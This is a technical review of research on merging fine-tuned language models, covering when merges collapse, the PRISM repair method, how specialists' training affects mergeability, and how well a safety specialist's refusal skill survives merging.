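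Many of the harmless merges are harmless because they contain very little of their specialists. Lee and colleagues shrink every task vector to the length of the shortest one. When they added the Instruct model, which had moved only slightly from the base, to Math and Coder, the score fell about a hundredfold and the three-way average finished 0.6 points above the base. A similar trio produced the garbled text in *FroM*, and the rescaling probably explains the difference. Rescaling can also remove a merge's benefits. A three-way Llama merge scored 62.0 without it and 60.0 with it, against 60.2 for the base.

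The clean gap between destructive and harmless merges also depends on the merge coefficient. Lowering it to 0.3 for Math and Coder reduces the score to 2.55 × 10⁻³, which is still above the threshold, but task arithmetic loses less than five points. That merge is neither destructive nor harmless by the paper's definitions.

### The two misses and the sign-conflict statistics

The score missed the merge of Coder with Coder-Instruct and the merge of Math with Finance. In both pairs, the specialists had moved a long way from the base in almost the same direction. If two task vectors have equal length and an angle $\varphi$ between them, the share of their mean square that counts as variance is

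$$\frac{1-\cos\varphi}{2} .$$

Math and Coder have a cosine of 0.26, which gives a share of 37%. As the cosine approaches 1, the share and the score both fall to zero, even if the shared movement is large enough to break the model.

The Coder pair is the harder failure to explain by interference. Averaging two nearly identical task vectors gives back nearly the same vector, so at a coefficient of 0.5 the merge is roughly the base model with half of Coder's MLP changes added. It lost 29 points even though there was no second skill to cause interference. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) also reports forgetting in merges of Qwen2.5 with its Coder version alone, although the losses were much smaller. Merging only the MLP layers may have added to the loss, because Coder's MLP layers were trained to work with Coder's attention layers. Lee and colleagues found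 that including the attention layers made almost no difference to PRISM, but PRISM changes the model so little that this is a weak test.

Lee and colleagues compared their score with simpler statistics by measuring the probability that a randomly chosen destructive merge has a higher value than a randomly chosen harmless one. This probability is 0.5 for a useless statistic, 1 for a perfect one and 0.98 for their score. Replacing the variance in their score with the mean square or the squared mean raises it to 1.00, and the lowest destructive value is then more than 20 times the highest harmless one. The squared mean measures the size of the averaged update and contains no disagreement. The length of the merged update therefore predicted collapse at least as well as the variance did, and it correctly identified both cases that their score missed. However, they tested their score on predictions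 made in advance and did not do the same for the length.

Destructive merges tended to have less sign conflict than harmless ones, the reverse of the expected pattern. On the same scale, the cancellation share scores 0.25, and a measure of incoherence that tracks sign disagreement almost perfectly scores 0.08. Two unrelated noise vectors of equal length have an expected cancellation share of $1-2/\pi$, or 0.36, and many of the harmless pairs are close to that. Math and Coder disagree in sign on only 42% of weights, compared with the 50% expected of perpendicular task vectors, because their task vectors point partly in the same direction.

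Lee and colleagues also merged two to eight models fine-tuned by one recipe. The cancellation share rose from 0.34 to 0.70, but every merge stayed within a point of the base model. Their coefficient shrinks as models are added, which helps to explain why no merge collapsed, but conflict alone clearly did no great harm. Sign disagreement is therefore a poor warning of collapse, and Yadav and colleagues' finding of conflicts between models trained on the same task supports this. The results are weaker evidence on whether sign disagreement makes a specialist lose some of its skill, because Lee and colleagues compare each merge with the base model, not with the specialists.

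### Training a pair until its merge fails

Most of these comparisons are between public models that differ in many ways. To control the training, Lee and colleagues built their own pair from Qwen2.5-1.5B. They continued pretraining one copy on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts, and computed the pair's score at eight points during the first billion tokens. The score grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, reaching 0.699 × 10⁻³. Merging the two models at that point was harmless, as predicted, with the merged model scoring 55.4 against 56.1 for the base. If the trend had continued, the pair's score would have crossed the threshold at about 7.5 billion tokens.

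They raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) fivefold instead of training for that long, then continued for another billion tokens. Both specialists improved in their own domains, with perplexity falling from 16.7 to 12.2 on Japanese text and from 7.2 to 7.0 on biomedical text. The score rose to 5.19 × 10⁻³, and the merge lost 20.3 points, again as predicted.

This is Lee and colleagues' best evidence that training can make a harmless merge collapse while the specialists improve at their own tasks. It can't show that disagreement is the cause, because the task vectors were also getting longer. They also don't report how each specialist did on the six general tasks. Training at the higher rate could have reduced the specialists' general ability before the merge.

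### What PRISM repairs

PRISM averages the task vectors first and then removes small entries from the average. In each layer it sets a threshold

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\bar V}\,\sqrt{2\ln N},$$

where $\bar V$ is the layer's mean variance and $N$ is its number of merged weights. The rule comes from signal processing, where it removes values that noise alone could plausibly produce. PRISM sets entries smaller than $\lambda$ to zero and moves the rest towards zero by $\lambda$. With a threshold of 0.10, averaged changes of 0.13, −0.04 and 0.02 become 0.03, 0 and 0. The merge coefficient then scales the result as usual.

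A layer of Qwen2.5-7B has about 200 million MLP weights, which puts the threshold at 6.2 standard deviations. Hardly any entries are that large, so PRISM has a second rule that keeps at least the largest 0.1% in each weight matrix. In the Math and Coder merge, PRISM's main example, this minimum determined which entries survived in every layer, and doubling or tripling the threshold gave exactly the same merged weights. PRISM therefore kept the top 0.1% of the averaged changes and shrank them, and the variance affected neither which entries it kept nor how much it shrank them.

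The resulting update is 2.2% as long as the plain average. To test whether this alone could explain the recovery, Lee and colleagues shrank the whole average to the same length without selecting entries. That merge scored 68.1 on the six tasks, against 67.8 for PRISM and 68.0 for the base, which is effectively a tie given a standard error of up to 0.8. At a coefficient of 1, uniform shrinking still scored 68.0, while PRISM fell to 64.8. Another variant, which kept the large entries without reducing them, produced an update nearly six times as long as PRISM's and scored 63.4. Making the update short enough therefore seems sufficient to restore performance on the general tests.

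A model that avoids collapse has not necessarily combined its parents' skills. On MATH, PRISM scored 30.2, compared with 53.6 for the maths specialist and 38.2 for the base. The retention formula gives

$$\frac{30.2-38.2}{53.6-38.2}=-52\%,$$

so the merge kept none of the maths specialist's gain and solved 40 fewer problems than the base model did. It also scored slightly below the base on both coding tests in the same set of runs.

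PRISM beat the base on code in a separate evaluation that used Qwen's own prompts and the EvalPlus versions of the two coding tests. HumanEval rose from 62.8 to 65.9 and MBPP from 69.8 to 71.2, and the stricter versions rose by 1.2 and 1.6 points. Uniform shrinking was slightly below the base on all four scores, so the entries PRISM keeps may carry some useful coding knowledge. But the HumanEval gain is five problems out of 164, and under the other prompts PRISM scored 5.5 points below the base. The maths specialist also beat the code specialist on HumanEval in this evaluation, 66.5 to 64.6, so the gain is hard to credit to Coder's skill in particular.

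PRISM returns the plain average when the cancellation share is below 0.1, because one specialist's change may then be useful rather than noisy. Math with Finance and Coder with Coder-Instruct both fall below that limit, so PRISM does not repair them, and the warning does not flag them either. In harmless merges, PRISM tends to lose the gains from averaging. The Llama merge of R1-Distill and Tulu-3 scored 62.6 with averaging and 59.6 with PRISM, barely above its base. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend plain averaging below the score threshold and PRISM above it. For a pair such as Math and Coder, keeping the base model would give much the same general performance as PRISM.

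### Collapse measured against the specialists

Cao and colleagues use "collapse" for a different kind of failure, a large loss relative to the specialists. They merged eight specialists for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and the damage varied widely by task. When they averaged the Qwen2.5-14B specialists, accuracy on sentiment fell only from 97.1 to 95.1, but accuracy on WNLI, a yes-or-no test of what a pronoun refers to, fell from 84.5 to 12.7. That is far below chance, so the merged model was consistently choosing the wrong answer. In their analysis, the difference between tasks was highly significant and the difference between merging methods was not, although DARE did much worse than the others on several models.

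The four weight-based measures that failed to predict these losses are all relative, meaning they stay the same if both task vectors double in length. Cao and colleagues therefore never tested absolute size, which was the best predictor in Lee and colleagues' data. The two studies agree on the measures they both tested, sign conflict and cosine.

Cao and colleagues also used their successful predictor, the distance between the specialists' internal activations, to improve a merge. In one group of eight, the worst task lost 70.8% under TIES. Replacing that task with more compatible ones reduced the worst loss to 17.8% in one new group and 19.1% in another. They prove that if two specialists' activations are a distance $\Delta$ apart, no merged model can be closer than $\Delta/2$ to both, whatever the merging method. This limits how well a merge can copy activations, which is not the same as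 how well it performs. The part of their theorem on how close a merge can get assumes that every weighted average of the specialists has the same low training loss, which already nearly rules out collapse.

*Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found no steady relationship between the size of a LoRA adapter's update and how well its skill survived merging. The adapters whose skills survived worst did have clearly larger updates, averaging 1.15 in length against 0.57 to 0.73 for the other groups. But the base model's existing ability at the task was a better predictor. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) reports that, for image models, the useful predictors differ between merging methods and gradient-based measures are the most consistent. A size threshold that catches outright collapse may therefore do little to help rank ordinary merges.

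### Removing the interaction does not restore the model

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, tested the role of interference by intervening inside collapsed models. For specialists A and B, let $h_0$, $h_A$, $h_B$ and $h_{AB}$ be the activations at one layer of the base model, of the base with either task vector added, and of the merge. The interaction is

$$I=h_{AB}-h_A-h_B+h_0 .$$

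If the effects of the two task vectors were additive, $I$ would be zero. A nonzero $I$ measures the part of the merged model's behaviour that neither task vector produces alone, which makes it a natural definition of interference.

Zhu merged six LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B at a merge coefficient of 1.5, and the average score on code fell from 0.91 to 0.42. Subtracting the interaction between the adapters at the end of the prompt, at the latest of the four layers Zhu tried, left the score unchanged in all three training runs. Removing it at every token as the model wrote still gave scores of only 0.25 to 0.39. Lowering the merge coefficient restored performance. The adapters' combined shift away from the base model was enough to break the merged model, even without the interaction.

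Some questions remain about this result. Removing a quarter of the interaction at every token raised the code score in all three runs, by 0.01 to 0.24, but made the model worse at predicting text the specialists had written. In a second experiment, on three adapters for Qwen2.5-7B, removing the interaction also brought almost no benefit, but only one run in three met Zhu's definition of a collapse. Both experiments used LoRA adapters, so the result may not apply to models made by continued pretraining, such as Math and Coder.

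Zhu also examined a common measure of output interference, which compares the merged model's next-token probabilities with those expected if the task vectors' effects added up. In the six-adapter collapse, TIES preserved code performance best, scoring 0.84, but had the highest measured interference, while DARE scored 0.18 and had less. When Zhu compared all the methods with the same expected output, their interference values were almost identical, even though their performance differed widely. The distance between the merged model's internal activations and the specialists' ranked the methods correctly, which fits Cao and colleagues' finding.

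Output measurements can still be useful if they capture the whole change in a model's outputs. *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026) describes a way to predict how far adding one task vector will move another specialist's outputs. On CLIP image models, this prediction had a correlation of 0.75 with the accuracy lost, compared with 0.12 for the cosine between task vectors. Zhu's output measure discards most of the change in outputs because it keeps only the non-additive part.

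## How the specialists' training affects the merge

TIES, DARE and PRISM all start from specialists that are already trained. A developer who trains the specialists can also change that training, which can greatly affect the merge. In the experiment with Japanese and biomedical text, further training at a higher learning rate made an otherwise harmless merge destructive.

### Training length

Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, trained specialists for eleven lengths of time, from 2 to 2,048 steps, and merged those trained for the same number of steps. They used CLIP on the usual eight image tasks and T5-Base on seven language tasks, and retuned the merge settings for every training length and each of three random seeds. They ran the experiment with full fine-tuning and again with LoRA adapters. An adapter stores each layer's update as a product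 $BA$ of two thin matrices, whose width is called the rank and was 8 in most of these tests.

| | Best common length | 2,048 steps | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CLIP, full fine-tuning** | | | |
| Averaging | 65.9 (2,048 steps) | 65.9 | 64.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 72.7 (256) | 69.8 | 72.6 |
| TIES | 75.8 (256) | 73.8 | 74.7 |
| **CLIP, adapters** | | | |
| Averaging | 65.4 (128) | 60.3 | 65.6 |
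| Task arithmetic | 67.0 (128) | 61.1 | 68.0 |
| TIES | 66.9 (128) | 50.7 | 67.1 |
| **T5-Base, full fine-tuning** | | | |
| Averaging | 65.2 (1,024) | 65.0 | 63.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.7 (256) | 70.1 | 75.0 |
| TIES | 75.7 (256) | 72.2 | 76.9 |

Under full fine-tuning, task arithmetic and TIES did best with specialists trained for 256 steps, although the specialists kept improving with further training. On T5-Base, the specialists' average accuracy rose from 78.2 to 81.9 between 256 and 2,048 steps, while the merged models got worse. Plain averaging barely declined, perhaps because it shrinks each update so much that a larger one helps somewhat, but it scored lowest throughout. With adapters on CLIP, every reported method declined, and TIES lost 16 points. TSV-Merge and Iso-C lost only about a point on fully fine-tuned CLIP models.

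The early-stopping column shows that specialists can merge better without scoring lower individually. On T5-Base, Horoi and colleagues checked validation accuracy every 100 steps, stopped after five checks without improvement, and kept the best checkpoint. The specialists trained for 485 steps on average, though this varied widely between tasks, and scored 82.3, practically the same as after 1,024 steps. Merging them gave scores more than four points higher than merging the 1,024-step specialists, under both task arithmetic and TIES.

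Horoi and colleagues attribute the decline to memorisation. After the first 100 steps on the image tasks, the hardest tenth of the training examples accounted for over half of the remaining loss. To measure memorisation, they trained 40 models per dataset, each with some examples left out, and compared confidence on an example between models that had trained on it and models that had not. The difference grew from 0.21 at 256 steps to 0.45 at 2,048 for hard examples and stayed near zero for easy ones. Merging also made the models forget hard examples disproportionately, though almost any damage to a model would probably do that, since it only just gets hard examples right. Removing the hardest examples from training made the merges worse, so some of what the specialists learn from them is useful.

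The evidence that later training increases interference is weaker. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, sign conflict rose only from 7.8% to 8.0%. Task-vector variance rose more than sixfold, but Horoi and colleagues computed it around zero instead of around the specialists' mean, so it measures the size of the changes. The typical large change became about 2.5 times as big. A smaller merge coefficient can offset this growth, and they retuned the coefficient at each training length, so the updates must have become worse in some other way too. TIES is a possible exception, because its coefficient was searched only down to 0.5 on images and 0.8 on language, which may have been too high to offset the growth.

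### A study with the opposite result for TIES

Kozodoi and colleagues found that TIES does better with overfitted specialists. They trained adapters for maths, code, instruction following, multilingual questions and safety on Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. For each specialist, they found the number of training steps that gave the lowest validation loss, then saved checkpoints at multiples of that number from 0.25 to 5. They merged the five specialists at each multiple and averaged the merged model's accuracy on the four skills other than safety.

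Plain averaging did best when specialists were trained for 0.25 to 0.75 times the ideal training length, and lost 14 to 23 points at five times that length. TIES peaked at 1.5 to 3 times the ideal length on the two smaller models and at 3 to 5 times on the largest. Across the three models, these peaks were 2.5 to 8.7 points above its scores at the ideal length. DARE-TIES changed less but also tended to do better with longer training, and task arithmetic fell in between. Kozodoi and colleagues hypothesize that long training gives specialists both more skill and more noise, and that trimming and sign election remove the noise.

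With adapters, both studies found that averaging favours short training. They disagree about TIES, and the differences that Kozodoi and colleagues point to don't clearly explain why. Kozodoi and colleagues used adapters of rank 16 instead of 8, but in Horoi and colleagues' tests a higher rank reduced the decline without eliminating it. Kozodoi and colleagues' models were mostly larger, but TIES also declined on T5-3B, a model of similar size. They kept the learning rate constant, but so did Horoi and colleagues on T5.

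The two studies may have covered mostly different ranges of training length. Horoi and colleagues' T5 specialists had processed about 66,000 examples by their peak at 256 steps and 524,000 by the end. Kozodoi and colleagues had 10,000 training examples per domain. If validation loss was lowest after one pass through them, even five times that length is only 50,000 examples, and TIES might still have been improving. But counting examples is a crude way to compare training across such different tasks and learning rates, and it can't explain why the performance of averaging fell so steeply.

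The merge settings also differed. Kozodoi and colleagues report searching over coefficients only for task arithmetic, and they set TIES to keep half of each update. At fixed settings, longer training enlarges the merged update much as a larger coefficient would, so the best training length for TIES may partly be the one that happens to make the update the right size. The result of averaging depends on whether $B$ and $A$ are multiplied first. Horoi and colleagues merged the products $BA$. Averaging $A$ and $B$ separately would also produce terms such as $B_1A_2$, which combine matrices from two specialists that were never trained together. Kozodoi and colleagues describe their result as a single merged adapter, which could come from either procedure.

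Both studies show that the checkpoint with the best validation score can be the wrong one to merge, and that the right one depends on the merging method. Neither study gives a training length that a developer could adopt without testing.

### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. *Enough is as good as a feast* compares specialists trained from Llama-3.1-8B in these two ways. The researchers merged the specialists in pairs, and the table gives each skill's average over the pairs that include its specialist.

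| | Maths | Code | Instructions | Logic puzzles | Ranking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervised specialists** | 61.9 | 60.5 | 63.9 | 86.2 | 52.8 | 65.1 |
| Merged by averaging | 52.0 | 56.0 | 49.2 | 30.8 | 51.6 | 47.9 |
| Merged by TIES | 56.8 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 | 51.3 | 49.9 |
| **Reinforcement-learning specialists** | 64.6 | 65.6 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 55.7 | 72.2 |
| Merged by averaging | 62.1 | 61.7 | 84.4 | 37.8 | 54.4 | 60.1 |
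| Merged by TIES | 63.3 | 64.3 | 90.0 | 64.6 | 53.1 | 67.1 |

Under TIES, the supervised specialists lost 23% of their average score, and those trained with reinforcement learning lost 7%. (The paper reports 19% for the supervised specialists because it gives their average as 61.5, but their five scores average 65.1.) The gap was similar under task arithmetic and DARE-TIES. The advantage of reinforcement learning also held for two other reinforcement-learning algorithms and for models with 3 and 24 billion weights. The study doesn't report the base model's scores on these tasks, so it's unknown what share of each specialist's gain survived the merge.

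The researchers give three reasons why specialists trained with reinforcement learning might merge better. One is that the model trains on its own answers, which it was already likely to produce, so each step changes the weights less. In support of this, supervised training on the model's own correct answers changed the weights much less than training on outside answers did.

Another is that the updates fade as the model succeeds. Reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's update by its advantage, which is how far its score lies above or below the average for that question. GRPO, the main algorithm in the study, also divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If answers score 1 or 0 and the model is right with probability $p$, the average size of the advantage is

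$$\mathbb E|A| = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)} ,$$

which is 1 when the model is right half the time and 0.2 when it is right 99% of the time. The researchers contrast this with supervised fine-tuning, which gives every example the same weight throughout. That overstates the difference, because the gradient on an example answer also shrinks as the model learns to predict it.

The last reason is that reinforcement learning also uses wrong answers. When the researchers removed wrong answers from training, the specialists' average score across maths, code and instruction following fell from 73.4 to 68.8, and they lost more performance when merged.

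The size of the updates could also explain the whole result, and the study did not control for it. The maths update had a length of 6.50 after supervised training and 0.78 after reinforcement learning, and the code and instruction updates differed by similar factors. The supervised runs used a learning rate five times that of the reinforcement learning runs. All the merges used the same settings, whatever the size of the updates. A fairer test would match the two kinds of update in length, or at least give each its own best merge coefficient. It would also have helped to merge the specialists trained on their own correct answers, whose updates were of intermediate length (2.36 for maths), but the study reports only the size of those updates.

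Some of the evidence concerns the direction of the updates. The reinforcement-learning specialists had fewer sign conflicts, especially among their largest changes, and shrinking an update doesn't alter its signs. But in other studies, sign conflict has been a poor predictor of failed merges. The study's other measure, the "conflict norm", multiplies two specialists' changes together, so making both updates eight times shorter would reduce it 64-fold with no change in direction. The researchers also moved each specialist towards its merge and, separately, the same distance in a random direction. The random move did little harm to either kind of specialist. Moving towards the merge harmed only the supervised specialist, but that specialist probably also had to move much further.

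The two kinds of specialist also had different starting points. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on the maths, code and instruction data. If all the reinforcement-learning specialists started from the same fine-tuned model, as the description suggests, they shared some of those skills, and merging cannot dilute a change that every parent shares. Results were mixed on the two tasks outside this warm-up. TIES lowered the ranking score slightly more after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. It lowered the puzzle score far less after reinforcement learning, but averaging removed over half of that score. The checks on other algorithms and model sizes used only the three warm-up tasks.

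### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Training can also prepare a specialist for being merged. From the point of view of specialist $t$, a merge by task arithmetic is a disturbance added to its weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_t+\Big[(\lambda-1)\,\tau_t+\lambda\sum_{s\neq t}\tau_s\Big].$$

The term in brackets shrinks the specialist's own update and adds everyone else's. Lee, Jung and Baik (2025), in *Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning*, start from this equation. The other specialists' updates are unknown during training, so they replace the disturbance with the worst one of limited size:

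$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

At each step, the method computes the gradient, moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes a second gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. In the chosen version, that first move is larger for large weights than for small ones. Training should then reach a flat region, where disturbing the weights has little effect on the loss.

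Their theory explains why flatness helps. Suppose a merge puts a share $\alpha$ on one specialist and $1-\alpha$ on the other. Leaving out higher-order terms, the merge's total loss on the two tasks differs from the weighted average of the specialists' total losses by at most

$$\tfrac12\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,(\kappa_s+\kappa_t)\,\|\theta_s-\theta_t\|^2 ,$$

where $\kappa_s$ and $\kappa_t$ are the largest curvatures of the loss at the two specialists. Sharpness-aware training lowers the curvature. Short training and reinforcement learning keep the distance small.

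The gains on CLIP were modest when the merge coefficient was tuned. The tests used two versions of CLIP that are about the same size but divide each picture into patches 32 or 16 pixels wide. On the 32-pixel version, task arithmetic rose from 68.2 to 69.5 and TIES from 74.6 to 75.5. On the 16-pixel version, task arithmetic rose by 3.4 points and TIES by 2.2. With an untuned coefficient of 0.4, task arithmetic gained far more, rising from 46.3 to 57.3 on the 32-pixel version and from 46.9 to 71.4 on the 16-pixel version. As with TIES, much of the benefit is that a badly chosen coefficient does less damage. In a small language test with four Flan-T5 specialists, the average rose from 46.5 to 51.5, but accuracy on sentiment fell from 64.1 to 45.3. The second gradient roughly doubles the training time.

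*SMAT* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same technique on Llama models with seven tasks, alongside its own method, which needs less compute. SMAT imitates a merge directly. On every fourth step, it multiplies the specialist's task vector by a random factor between 0.2 and 1, drops half of its entries as DARE does, adds random noise to stand in for the other specialists, and trains on the loss at the resulting weights. The merged scores below are averages over five merging methods.

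| | 1B specialists | 1B merged | Training time | 8B specialists | 8B merged | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.4 | 42.0 | 1 | 62.9 | 56.0 | 1 |
| Sharpness-aware | 55.2 | 44.0 | 2.9 | 62.1 | 57.0 | 2.7 |
| SMAT | 56.6 | 45.8 | 1.02 | 61.2 | 58.5 | 1.01 |

SMAT gained about twice as much as sharpness-aware training and took almost no extra time, but it needs 12% to 24% more memory than ordinary fine-tuning. The 8-billion-weight specialists became slightly worse on their own tasks but merged better. Gu and colleagues tuned the merge coefficient separately for each kind of training, so the gains don't come from a fixed coefficient that happened to suit one kind.

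### Resolving Interference

Resolving Interference, which Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Not to Interfere*, introduced, adapts specialists after their normal training. It needs sample inputs from every task in the merge but no correct answers. On its own task, the adapted specialist should predict what the original specialist predicts. On the other tasks, it should predict what the base model predicts, as if it had never been fine-tuned. Writing $p_\theta$ for the predictions of a model with weights $\theta$, and $D_i$ for the inputs of task $i$, the objective for specialist $i$ is

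$$\min_{\tau}\;\mathbb E_{x\in D_i}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_i}\,\|\,p_{\theta_0+\tau}\big)+\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb E_{x\in D_j}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}\,\|\,p_{\theta_0+\tau}\big),$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. Training starts from the specialist's existing task vector.

Ramesh and colleagues tested this on CLIP. They took a specialist that reads house numbers with 97.6% accuracy and added the task vectors of seven other specialists at full strength, which reduced its accuracy to 41.0%. With the adapted task vectors, accuracy fell only to 94.9%. The adapted specialists still closely reproduced the originals' predictions on their own tasks, so they had not simply moved back to the base model.

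In merges of five public specialists built on Llama-3.1-8B, adaptation raised the average score from 65.1 to 66.9 for task arithmetic and from 64.7 to 67.6 for TIES. Most of the TIES gain came from instruction following, which rose from 44.4 to 54.6; the specialist alone scored 60.8. The best merge scored 66.0 without adaptation and 68.9 with it. On Gemma-2-9B, where merging had caused little loss even without adaptation, the best score rose from 71.3 to 72.1.

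Adaptation took 500 training steps per specialist on one data-centre GPU. In the language experiments, Ramesh and colleagues adapted the specialists on the test questions without the answers, which may have inflated the results. In the image experiments, they also tried other inputs. One merging method scored 85.4 without adaptation, 88.7 after adaptation on test images and 89.0 after adaptation on training images, so the gain in the image experiments didn't depend on seeing the test set. Adapting on unrelated photographs gave about half of that gain.

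### What only the developer can do

A developer who controls the training can save checkpoints during training, merge several of them and keep the training length that works best for each task. They can also lower the learning rate, use reinforcement learning where a program can check the answers, or add a method such as SMAT from the start. Someone who downloads finished models usually gets only one checkpoint of each.

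Scaling down a downloaded model's task vector shrinks what the model learned early and what it memorised late by the same factor, so it doesn't recover an earlier checkpoint. Horoi and colleagues' long-trained specialists merged worse even with a freshly tuned coefficient, which suggests that rescaling doesn't fully make up for the longer training. They recommend that developers publish at least one intermediate checkpoint, from around the point where validation accuracy levels off.

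Resolving Interference is the main option for people merging models they didn't train, since it needs only the released weights, the shared base and some sample inputs. But it makes merging less attractive, because every specialist has to be trained again, and adding another later would mean adapting the existing ones to its task as well.

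## Safety as one of five merged skills

A developer who controls the training can also treat safety as one more skill, by training a specialist to refuse harmful requests and merging it with the others. MergeBench, by He and colleagues, does this with specialists in safety, maths, code, instruction following and multilingual skill. All five go through the same merge, so losses in safety can be compared directly with losses in the other skills. Safety was preserved about as well as the task skills on instruction-tuned base models, but less well in a similar experiment where the base models probably had no instruction tuning.

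### Five specialists on eight base models

He and colleagues started from the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion. They trained five specialists from each of these eight base models by supervised fine-tuning for two passes over the data. They also used reinforcement learning to train the maths specialists based on the 8 and 9 billion-weight models.

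| Domain | Training examples | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 348,000 | WildGuardTest, HarmBench, DoAnythingNow, XSTest |
| Maths | 591,000, plus 72,000 for reinforcement learning | GSM8K, MATH |
| Code | 110,000 | HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Instruction following | 30,000 | IFEval |
| Multilingual skill | 6,000 | Translated versions of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag |

The safety data mix harmful requests, some of them disguised, with harmless ones, so the specialist should learn when to answer as well as when to refuse.

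He et al. tested averaging, task arithmetic, Fisher merging, RegMean, TIES and DARE, along with two methods that use masks to select entries. Consensus TA keeps only the parts of a task-arithmetic update that matter to at least two specialists. Localize-and-Stitch trains a mask to find the entries each specialist needs and adds only those to the base model.

Across all eight base models and five domains, the merges kept between 83.0% (Fisher merging) and 89.7% (Localize-and-Stitch) of the specialists' scores. The choice of base model made a larger difference than the choice of merging method. Task arithmetic kept 80% on average on the four pretrained models and 95% on the four instruction-tuned ones. He et al. report only averages over the five domains, which could hide a large loss of safety.

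### Safety against the other four skills

*CoMerge* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a breakdown by domain for three of the instruction-tuned models. It adapts MergeBench's test procedure, generally uses the best settings that He and colleagues found for each method, and leaves out Fisher merging and Consensus TA. The table shows the percentage of each specialist's score that the merged model kept.

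| | Safety | Maths | Code | Instructions | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | | | | | |
| Averaging | 94.4 | 96.8 | 100.8 | 71.8 | 91.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 99.2 | 96.1 | 101.2 | 86.9 | 93.6 |
| TIES | 97.9 | 95.8 | 103.4 | 85.2 | 92.4 |
| DARE | 94.6 | 95.4 | 101.6 | 70.4 | 92.1 |
| RegMean | 91.7 | 84.5 | 72.2 | 59.4 | 80.3 |
| Localize-and-Stitch | 97.1 | 101.0 | 92.9 | 80.9 | 94.2 |
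| **Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct** | | | | | |
| Averaging | 97.3 | 92.2 | 100.6 | 91.2 | 95.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 96.7 | 87.1 | 103.6 | 84.9 | 97.7 |
| TIES | 97.1 | 93.2 | 101.3 | 91.0 | 97.3 |
| DARE | 96.2 | 87.9 | 102.4 | 84.4 | 97.9 |
| RegMean | 97.1 | 93.4 | 104.5 | 89.3 | 97.6 |
| Localize-and-Stitch | 97.6 | 95.3 | 96.7 | 93.2 | 99.3 |
| **Gemma-2-2B-it** | | | | | |
| Averaging | 90.0 | 81.7 | 94.3 | 95.7 | 99.8 |
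| Task arithmetic | 89.7 | 81.3 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| TIES | 90.1 | 82.0 | 93.5 | 90.1 | 103.1 |
| DARE | 91.6 | 78.3 | 92.6 | 84.0 | 106.5 |
| RegMean | 89.9 | 85.8 | 93.6 | 92.8 | 103.7 |
| Localize-and-Stitch | 96.1 | 82.6 | 87.5 | 65.5 | 98.1 |

Safety was never the worst-preserved skill in these 18 merges. It was better preserved than maths in 15 of them and than instruction following in 14, with one tie, but worse preserved than code in 14 and than multilingual skill in 11. Instruction following declined most on the larger Llama, perhaps because an answer passes IFEval only if it satisfies every instruction in the prompt.

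These percentages are simple ratios, so they overstate how much of a specialist's gain a merge kept wherever the base model was already good. That probably applies to multilingual skill, whose specialist had only about 6,000 training examples, and to safety, because instruction-tuned models usually refuse many harmful requests before any specialist training. Zheng and colleagues don't report the base models' scores, so the share of the gain that survived merging is unknown. The percentages also depend on the test procedure. On the larger Llama, RegMean kept 78% on average here and 90% in MergeBench.

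CoMerge, Zheng and colleagues' own method, gives each specialist a separate merge coefficient for every block of weights, or 1,445 in total on the larger Llama. It tunes them by preference training, which makes one answer to a prompt more likely and another less likely. The preferred answer comes from the specialist for the prompt's domain, and the rejected one comes from an ordinary task-arithmetic merge. On the larger Llama, the merged model reached 103.4% of the safety specialist's score and 99.5% of the instruction specialist's. On Gemma, it reached only 90.0% of the safety specialist's score, the same as averaging. Training all the weights of a merged model on preferences did no better there (88.7%), so badly chosen coefficients don't fully explain the loss on Gemma.

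### What the safety specialist contributes

Measuring the safety specialist's contribution requires comparing the merge with the same merge without it. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes scores for every combination of five specialists in the same five domains, on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The specialists scored so poorly outside their own domains that the base models had probably not been instruction-tuned. The merges used task arithmetic with a fixed total coefficient divided equally among the specialists, so each added specialist reduced the others' coefficients.

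The table shows the percentage of each specialist's score that the five-way merge kept, averaged over the tests in each domain. The paper's labels for four of the specialists don't match their scores, so the column labels here are based on the scores.

| | Safety | Maths | Code | Instructions | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 | 70 | 90 | 46 | 98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43 | 37 | 82 | 66 | 102 |

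Safety ranks fourth of the five skills on both models. On the larger model, the safety specialist refused 81.6% of HarmBench's harmful requests, and a merge of the other four specialists refused 33.8%. Adding the safety specialist to make a five-way merge raised the rate to 42.8%, closing only 9 points of the 48-point gap. On the smaller model, adding it closed 2 points of a 56-point gap.

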